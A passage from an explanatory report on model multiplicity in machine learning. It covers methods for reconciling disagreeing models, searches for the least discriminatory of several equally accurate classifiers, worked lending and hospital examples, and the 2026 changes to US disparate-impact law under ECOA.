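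The table again shows accuracy relative to averaging the original 25 forecasts. It also shows how much disagreement changed from the original models. Disagreement is the share of cases on which two models differ by more than five percentage points, averaged over all pairs.

| Method | Measure | Adult | COMPAS | Mobility | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise reconciliation | Accuracy | +0.3% | −0.7% | +1.0% | +2.6% |
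| | Disagreement | −99.7% | −99.8% | −90.5% | −96.1% |
| Local patching | Accuracy | −0.5% | −1.8% | −0.8% | −4.2% |
| | Disagreement | −40.0% | −18.9% | −20.8% | −21.9% |
| All three methods | Accuracy | +0.3% | −0.7% | +0.9% | +2.4% |
| | Disagreement | −98.8% | −99.0% | −87.7% | −95.6% |

The fall in disagreement is less impressive than it looks, because a developer could remove all disagreement by replacing each of the 25 forecasts with their average. Accuracy is a harder test than agreement. Pairwise reconciliation was more accurate than the average on three data sets, but the best single model did about as well or better on all but the mobility data. Local patching alone lost accuracy on every data set, possibly because it relied on only five similar cases.

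Haghighat and colleagues value local patching mainly because it brings forecasts closer to the outcomes of similar people, including where all the models share an error. They measure closeness by the average absolute difference between a forecast and the outcomes of 30 similar cases. But overconfident forecasts can score better on this measure. If 70% of the similar cases have an outcome of 1, the average difference is 0.42 for a forecast of 70% and 0.30 for a forecast of 100%. Majority voting, which tends to give more extreme numbers, scored better on this measure than local patching on all four data sets.

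### From an agreed probability to a decision

Two models can give nearly the same probabilities and still lead to different decisions. If a hospital treats patients whose predicted risk exceeds 50%, a patient whose risk is 49% under one model and 51% under the other would be treated only under the second. Du, Ngo and Wu (2024) prove in *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* that reconciling models can improve their forecasts while making the resulting decisions worse.

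Their proof uses two equally common types of patient, one never ill and the other always ill. With numbers chosen for convenience, one model gives the healthy type a 45% risk and the ill type 35%, while the other gives them 55% and 45%. Half of all patients are ill, which matches the second model's average forecast but is ten points above the first model's. The procedure therefore adds ten points to both of the first model's forecasts.

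| First model | Forecast for healthy patients | Forecast for ill patients | Brier score | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reconciliation | 45% | 35% | 0.3125 | 50% |
| After reconciliation | 55% | 45% | 0.3025 | 100% |

Before the correction, the hospital would have treated nobody, which was the right decision for the healthy half of the patients. After the correction, it would treat only the healthy patients. Both models were already poor, so the example shows what can go wrong rather than what usually happens.

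Du and colleagues propose a procedure, ReDCal, that finds people for whom the two models recommend different actions. It corrects a model's average forecast for that group, then adjusts the forecasts so that the hospital can accurately estimate the loss from each action. In experiments with photographs of everyday objects and images of skin lesions, ReDCal reduced the loss from decisions on new data more than Reconcile did, but improved the Brier score less.

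Some conflicts can remain even then, because ReDCal counts a disagreement only if, under at least one model, the two actions differ in expected loss by more than a set margin. Suppose either kind of wrong decision has a loss of 1 and the margin is 0.1. Forecasts of 46% and 54% then lead to opposite decisions, but under each forecast the expected losses differ by only 0.08, so ReDCal does not resolve the conflict.

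ReDCal also requires its user to specify in advance how bad each kind of error is, which can't be determined from the forecasts. If two reconciled models give an applicant a 66% chance of repaying, a lender that considers both errors equally bad approves the loan, but a lender that considers a wrong approval three times as bad as a wrong refusal requires a chance above 75% and refuses it.

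## Must a developer look for the equally accurate classifier with the smallest group disparities?

So far the complaint has come from individuals, and for each applicant who would prefer classifier c, another would usually prefer b. Tied classifiers can also treat whole groups differently. Suppose the lender's 100 applicants are 50 women and 50 men, spread unevenly over the four cells.

| Cell (x₁, x₂) | Women | Men | True outcome |
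|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 16 | 9 | default |
| (0,1) | 13 | 12 | repay |
| (1,0) | 5 | 20 | repay |
| (1,1) | 16 | 9 | default |

All four linear classifiers still classify 75 applicants correctly, but their approval rates for women and men differ. The last row adds the two-question decision tree, which classifies everyone correctly.

| Classifier | Women approved | Men approved | Gap in approval | Recall, women | Recall, men | Gap in recall |
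|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 68% | 82% | 14 points | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| b | 26% | 24% | 2 points | 72% | 38% | 35 points |
| c | 10% | 40% | 30 points | 28% | 63% | 35 points |
| d | 68% | 82% | 14 points | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Decision tree | 36% | 64% | 28 points | 100% | 100% | 0 |

No overall measure distinguishes classifier b from classifier c, but men are four times as likely as women to get a loan under c and almost equally likely under b.

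### A disparity that another model would avoid

Black and colleagues argue that multiplicity undermines a defence lenders often give for gaps like the one under c, which is that accurate prediction requires them. If b predicts default exactly as well as c, the lender doesn't need c's 30-point gap to be accurate. Black and colleagues add that a developer who selects on accuracy alone has no reason to expect a small gap, and may pick the tied model with the largest one.

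The American doctrine of disparate impact closely fits this argument, because it can make a practice unlawful even if nobody intended to discriminate. Dai and colleagues describe how a case proceeds. The plaintiff first shows that a company's decisions favour one group, for example that a bank approves more men than women. The company may reply that the practice is a business necessity, typically because its algorithm is the most accurate available and the disparity comes with that accuracy. Even if this defence succeeds, the plaintiff can win by presenting a less discriminatory alternative, a practice that serves the same purpose equally well but with a smaller disparity. Classifier b would be such an alternative to c.

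The official commentary on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) used to require a lender to show that it could not reasonably meet its business need as well by "means that are less disparate in their impact". Black and colleagues concluded in 2022 that lenders risked liability if they did not adopt the least discriminatory of several equally accurate models.

Requiring a developer to look for a better model demands more than requiring it to adopt one that someone has already found. In the three-step procedure, the plaintiff has to produce the alternative, which is difficult without the lender's data. Dai and colleagues discuss a 2024 proposal by Black and others that would shift this work to the company. Under the proposal, a company could not claim its model was necessary until it had searched for equally accurate models with different disparities, since these probably exist. According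 to *Allocation Multiplicity*, some courts have already expected defendants to make a reasonable search.

The table also shows why "least discriminatory" needs a definition. Classifier b narrows the gap in approval the most, but it does so by refusing 25 people who would have repaid, 20 of them men. Measured by recall, a and d are the fairest of the four linear classifiers, because they approve every woman and every man who would repay. The decision tree has no gap in recall either, but its gap in approval is 28 points, since 32 of the men and only 18 of the women would repay. Using the tree would remove the individual complaint about arbitrary choice but leave the gap in approval almost as large as under c. The lender could call that gap necessary, because no rule with equal approval rates would be right about everyone.

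### How much fairer is the fairest model?

The argument matters in practice only if equally accurate models differ enough in their disparities. Dai and colleagues tested this by comparing the fairest model in a Rashomon set with randomly chosen models from the same set.

They start with the best possible predictor and reverse some of its decisions. For someone with a probability p of a good outcome, a reversal lowers expected accuracy, over N people, by

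|2p − 1| / N.

Reversing a decision barely reduces accuracy when p is close to 50%, but reduces it by 1/N when the outcome is certain. The developer can narrow the gap in approval rates by refusing people in the favoured group or approving people in the other. Within a group, each of these reversals narrows the gap by the same amount, so the developer should start with the ones that reduce accuracy least. The algorithm sorts the people in each group by how close their p is to 50%, then finds the best number of decisions to reverse in each group within the tolerance.

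Suppose there are 50 applicants in each of two groups, and the best predictor approves 30 from the first and 20 from the second. Reversing one decision can narrow the 20-point gap in approval rates by two points, so ten reversals can close it. This lowers accuracy by 0.4 percentage points if the ten people all have probabilities of 48% or 52%, and by two points if the nearest available people are at 40% or 60%. The accuracy lost by equalizing approval rates therefore depends on how many people are close to the threshold.

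Dai and colleagues estimated these probabilities with logistic regression for three data sets. On German Credit, with 1,000 people, and Heritage Health, with 184,308, some assignment of predictions closed the gap while lowering accuracy by less than half a percentage point. On Adult, closing the gap lowered accuracy by slightly more than two points. They consider this loss acceptable and cite case studies of earlier searches, but on 46,443 people it means about 930 more wrong predictions. A lender could reasonably deny that models that differ by this much are equally accurate.

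A model drawn at random from the set was much less fair than the fairest one at the same tolerance. Repeated draws helped on German Credit. With a tolerance of two points, the fairest 2.5% of random models had a gap at least 46% smaller than the best predictor's. Dai and colleagues suggest that a developer could match this by keeping the fairest of 40 draws, but 40 independent draws have only about a 64% chance of including such a model. On Heritage Health, random draws from all possible assignments helped little, and draws of logistic regressions did better.

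Most developers don't choose a model at random, however. Dai and colleagues show that with enough data the average model in their set falls short of the best predictor by the full tolerance, so a random draw with a two-point tolerance is typically two points worse. A developer who keeps the most accurate model would start closer to that predictor, with whatever disparity between groups it has. The comparison still supports a deliberate search, because high accuracy doesn't in itself push the disparity towards zero.

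### Searching within a real model family

Dai and colleagues place no restriction on the model family, so the fairest assignment of predictions may not match any model a lender could train. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon Sets* (Langlade, Ferry and colleagues, 2025) limits the search to a specific family and uses a solver to prove how small or large the disparity can be within it.

The search has two steps. A solver first finds the lowest error rate that any model in the family can achieve on the training data. The second problem keeps the same family but changes the goal:

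- minimise the rate of positive predictions in group 1 minus the rate in group 2;
- keep the error rate within the tolerance of the lowest one;
- use no more than a set number of non-zero weights, or of nodes, so that people can still read the model.

Reversing the sign of the objective gives the other extreme, without the solver having to list the models in between. Like Marx and colleagues' search, the solver counts actual errors instead of using a smooth substitute.

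Langlade and colleagues applied this to scoring systems, like those built for the Catalan prisons, and to decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that branches can rejoin. One of their data sets records whether credit card customers in Taiwan defaulted. The table shows the two extremes for models on this data, averaged over five random samples of 500 customers.

| Family and size limit | Least favourable to women | Most favourable to women |
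|---|---|---|
| Scoring systems, up to 15 weights | women predicted to default 18.5 points more often than men | 7.7 points less often |
| Scoring systems, up to 9 weights | 9.8 points more often | 1.7 points more often |
| Decision diagrams, up to 4 nodes | 27.3 points more often | 19.7 points less often |

The tolerance here is 5% of the gap between the lowest error rate and the error rate of a rule that always predicts the more common outcome. If those two rates were 16% and 22%, the tolerance would be 0.3 percentage points. Even a tolerance this small allows a wide range of disparities in two of the three rows.

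For the scoring systems with up to nine weights, Langlade and colleagues conclude that a disparity against women is unavoidable, and they suggest that such proofs could support a business necessity defence. The averages don't fully support their conclusion. The best result for women varied between samples with a standard deviation of 11 points, which is so large that at least one sample must have contained an acceptable model that predicted default less often for women than for men.

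The choice of model family matters even more. Decision diagrams on the same data could favour either sex by a wide margin. Each node may weigh several facts at once, though, so a four-node diagram is less simple than it sounds. A proof that no fair scoring system exists would not help a lender who could just as well have used a decision diagram. In a dispute about necessity, the lender would also have to justify the limit of nine weights.

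All these disparities were measured on training data. *Allocation Multiplicity* cites earlier research in which models that were less discriminatory on training or validation data became more discriminatory in use. Searching over many models makes this more likely, because the selected model's small disparity may be partly due to chance. A developer therefore needs fresh data to check that disparity. Dai and colleagues did such a check on the Adult dataset, using separate portions of the data to estimate probabilities, set thresholds and measure disparity, and found that their results held.

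### Ten candidates for five places

Searches of this kind compare models. When places are scarce, what matters is who gets them, and *Allocation Multiplicity* argues that even a large set of models covers few of the possible answers. Ten people compete for five places, and six of the ten are qualified. Two equally good models each pick four qualified people and one unqualified person, but not the same ones. The number of ways to do equally well is

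(ways to choose 4 of the 6 qualified) × (ways to choose 1 of the 4 unqualified) = 15 × 4 = 60.

The two models' selections are two of the 60 equally useful ones. Each qualified person is selected in two thirds of the 60 and each unqualified person in a quarter, so nobody is left out of all of them. The number of equally useful selections grows quickly with the number of people. If 50 of 100 people are qualified, and 21 of the 25 people selected are qualified, there are about 2 × 10¹⁹.

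To see how many of these selections real models produce, the researchers simulated a hospital that gives a fixed number of patients extra care. A patient counted as qualified if they had at least a certain number of chronic illnesses the following year. Each of the 250 simulations had 1,000 candidates, and the researchers generated near-best models in four ways: changing the features, resampling the training data, shuffling its order, and adjusting the weights of a trained neural network. Many models selected the same patients. In one setting, adjusting the weights produced 999 models on average but only 54 different selections.

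The models' selections also resembled each other, with two of them agreeing about a patient roughly 95% of the time, compared with 75% for two random selections from the full set. Depending on the method, between 10% and 30% of qualified patients were never selected. In the original hospital data, Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to be selected. The researchers measured this by dividing the average number of illnesses among selected Black patients by the average among selected white patients, so a ratio above 1 indicates discrimination against Black patients. The lowest ratio from any of the four methods was about 1.2, although an equally useful selection with a ratio of about 0.9 existed.

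A lender or hospital can't simply use the better selections, because they depend on hindsight. The selection with a ratio of 0.9 was made by ranking patients according to the illnesses they turned out to have. In a legal dispute, a plaintiff would need an alternative that the hospital could have followed at the time. The researchers accept that many of the selections are hard to find with the information available, but they see the existence of these selections as a reason to collect more information, since features and training data that make some qualified patients look risky will do so in every near-best model.

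Their simulations also include a method that the hospital could use immediately. It gives three quarters of the places to the patients with the highest predictions and fills the rest by a weighted lottery among the patients ranked next. When 25% of patients were selected and 32% were qualified, 86.9% of the patients chosen by this method were qualified, compared with 87.3% to 87.7% for the models. The lottery gives a chance to patients whom every model ranks just below the cut-off, but it can't help those whom all the models rank far down the list.

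### Can a developer improve the model without searching the set?

Searching for the fairest model is slow, and the result may not carry over to new people. In *Reimagining Meaningful Model Multiplicity* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), Globus-Harris and Garg propose the narrower question of whether any model in a family does better for a particular group than the family's most accurate model does. If one does, they call the multiplicity "meaningful".

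In the loan example, classifier c is correct for 74% of the women and 76% of the men. Classifier b is correct for 90% of the women, and classifier a is correct for 82% of the men, so there is meaningful multiplicity for both groups. There is none between a and d, since each is correct for 68% of the women and 82% of the men. They still disagree about 50 applicants, but this definition does not cover those applicants' individual complaints.

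Meaningful multiplicity lets the developer combine classifiers to improve accuracy. A lender could use b for women and a for men and be right about 86 of the 100 applicants, more than any single linear classifier. Globus-Harris and Garg provide methods for combining models that improve on the most accurate one for every affected group at once, with guarantees for new data. But better accuracy for each group does not make approval rates more equal. The combination of b and a would approve 26% of women and 82% of men.

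#### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Two standards for predicted probabilities explain when no such improvement is left. Let p(x) be the forecast for a person with recorded facts x, let y be 1 if they repay and 0 if they default, and let C be a collection of functions used as tests. The forecasts are multiaccurate if, for every c in C,

|average of c(x) × (y − p(x))| ≤ α,

where α is a small allowance for error. If c(x) is 1 for women and 0 for men, the test checks that the average forecast for women matches the share of women who repay. Globus-Harris and Garg use tests that combine a group with a model from the family. One of them would look at the women whom classifier b approves and compare their average forecast with their repayment rate.

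Multicalibration is stricter. It requires that, for every group g and every forecast value v,

|average of (y − v) among members of g whose forecast is v| ≤ α.

Suppose 50 women are each given a 30% chance of repaying and another 50 are each given a 70% chance, but half of each set repay. The average forecast for women is 50%, which matches their repayment rate, so the forecasts pass a multiaccuracy test for women as a group. They fail multicalibration, which requires that 30% of the women with a 30% forecast repay.

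Globus-Harris and Garg prove that multiaccuracy with respect to all combinations of groups and models rules out meaningful multiplicity. A short calculation for squared error gives the idea. Within a group, compare the forecasts p with the predictions h of any other model:

average (y − h)² − average (y − p)² = average (p − h)² + 2 × average (y − p)(p − h).

The tests can check whether the errors y − p are unrelated to both h and p within the group. If they are, the last term is zero. The rest can't be negative, so h does no better than p for that group. Globus-Harris and Garg also show that a developer can reach this standard with a manageable number of ordinary training runs.

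When the law or the developer's own policy limits disparities, they recommend building multicalibrated forecasts and then adjusting the decisions to meet the limit. They prove that this achieves a combination of accuracy and fairness at least as good as any method that searches a Rashomon set of classifiers.

Dai and colleagues' algorithm in effect sets a different approval threshold for each group, although they present it as a search of the set. It takes estimated probabilities and reverses the decisions closest to 50%. The method is only as reliable as those estimates. If a lender estimates that certain applicants have a 48% chance of repaying but the true figure is 30%, each approval lowers accuracy ten times as much as expected. Multicalibration is meant to prevent such errors within each group.

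Separate thresholds create a legal difficulty for lenders because ECOA prohibits them from considering sex, race and certain other characteristics in their decisions. Using threshold b for women and a for men would plainly take sex into account. Dai and colleagues report that legal scholars disagree about how far a developer may use such information to reduce disparities. They distinguish methods that use it while building a model from a search that trains models without it and compares their disparities afterwards. The search is easier to defend, but it was less effective in their experiments.

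### When equal rates make individual decisions less stable

Reducing the disparity between groups can make individual decisions more arbitrary. Suppose every equally accurate model rejects the same 40 women, all of whom have about the same chance of repaying. To equalise approval rates, the lender has to approve ten of them. There are almost 850 million ways to choose the ten, all with the same approval rates and about the same accuracy. If the ten are chosen at random for each model, each woman has a 25% chance of approval, and two models disagree on an average of 15 of the 40 women, compared with none before the change.

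In *Individual Arbitrariness and Group Fairness* (2023), Long, Hsu and colleagues demonstrated the problem by applying established methods for reducing group disparities to real student data. Accuracy and group fairness looked good afterwards, but about 20% of the students had predictions close to a coin flip because competing models gave them conflicting results. The researchers recommended that developers measure arbitrariness alongside accuracy and group fairness, and combine several models to make predictions more consistent.

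Dai and colleagues later derived the probability that a random model in their set reverses a given person's prediction, and found that it depends on how certain the prediction is and on features of the data set. Their fairness algorithm first changes decisions about the people whose predictions are least certain, because this reduces accuracy the least. Reducing group disparities will therefore tend to change decisions about borderline applicants, who already have the most reason to complain about the choice of model.

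Small disparities and consistent predictions can still go together. Singh and Castillo selected their 78 models partly for similar error rates across groups, and the models still gave the same prediction for most people. *Allocation Multiplicity* reports the opposite problem in the hospital simulations, where the models' predictions were so similar that some qualified patients had no chance under any of them.

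The lender in the example could avoid the arbitrariness by deciding how to choose the ten women. It could rank them by estimated probability, if the differences are large enough to trust, or hold a lottery and say so. It could also approve all 40, which would apply the most-favourable rule to that group. Requiring equal approval rates doesn't by itself settle which method to use, so a developer who searches for the fairest model still owes individuals an explanation of how it chose among them.

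### What American law requires in December 2026

Federal regulators no longer accept the legal argument that Black and colleagues made for lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation B, the rules that implement ECOA. In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April 2026, the CFPB took the position that ECOA "does not authorize disparate-impact liability". The rule takes effect on 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026).

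The CFPB relies mainly on the wording of ECOA. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under the main federal laws on employment and housing discrimination, but it examines each law separately and looks for language about effects. The CFPB finds no such language in ECOA, and the Court has never ruled on whether ECOA allows these claims. The old version of Regulation B relied instead on ECOA's legislative history. A 1976 Senate report said that courts and agencies could consider the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives, and cited employment cases as a guide.

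The change is part of a wider federal policy. An April 2025 executive order called for an end to disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing such claims, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued the CFPB in the federal district court in Massachusetts. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which represents them, says in its press release *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) that they are challenging the end of disparate-impact liability, a narrower ban on discouraging people from applying for credit, and restrictions on credit programmes designed for disadvantaged groups. Law360's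 *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this as the second lawsuit against the rule. NCLC argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that the CFPB has departed from 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, the courts and regulators.

Several states also reject the federal position. The attorneys general of 14 states jointly issued the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* on 17 September 2026 (date from the National Fair Housing Alliance, NFHA, 2026). They maintain that disparate-impact liability remains enforceable and that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite laws passed by Congress. They include loans among the opportunities that civil rights laws protect. The guidance creates no new obligations, so its practical effect depends on each state's laws and on what its attorney general chooses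 to enforce.

Under the CFPB's reading, a lender that deploys c when b is available does not violate ECOA by virtue of the 30-point gap alone. If the loans are mortgages, the lender may still face a disparate-impact claim under the Fair Housing Act, a type of claim the Supreme Court accepted in 2015. State law may impose further obligations. Choosing c because it favours men would be intentional discrimination, which the new rule does not permit. Black and colleagues warn that multiplicity can make such a motive hard to detect, since the lender can point to c's accuracy.

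Lenders in New Jersey face the opposite pressure. The state's disparate-impact rules took effect in late 2025, and the Mortgage Bankers Association, an industry group, sued to block them in September 2026. Lee (2026) reports in *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules* that the association's lawyers call the rules the most expansive in the country. The association argues that the state is pushing lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids, according to Romero (2026) in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*.

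That objection is stronger against some searches than others. A lender that sets a different threshold for each race makes an applicant's race part of the decision. A lender that trains several models without racial data, finds them equally accurate and deploys the one with the smallest gap between racial groups applies the same rule to everyone. Race still influences the choice of model, but on Kim's argument no applicant was entitled to a different one.
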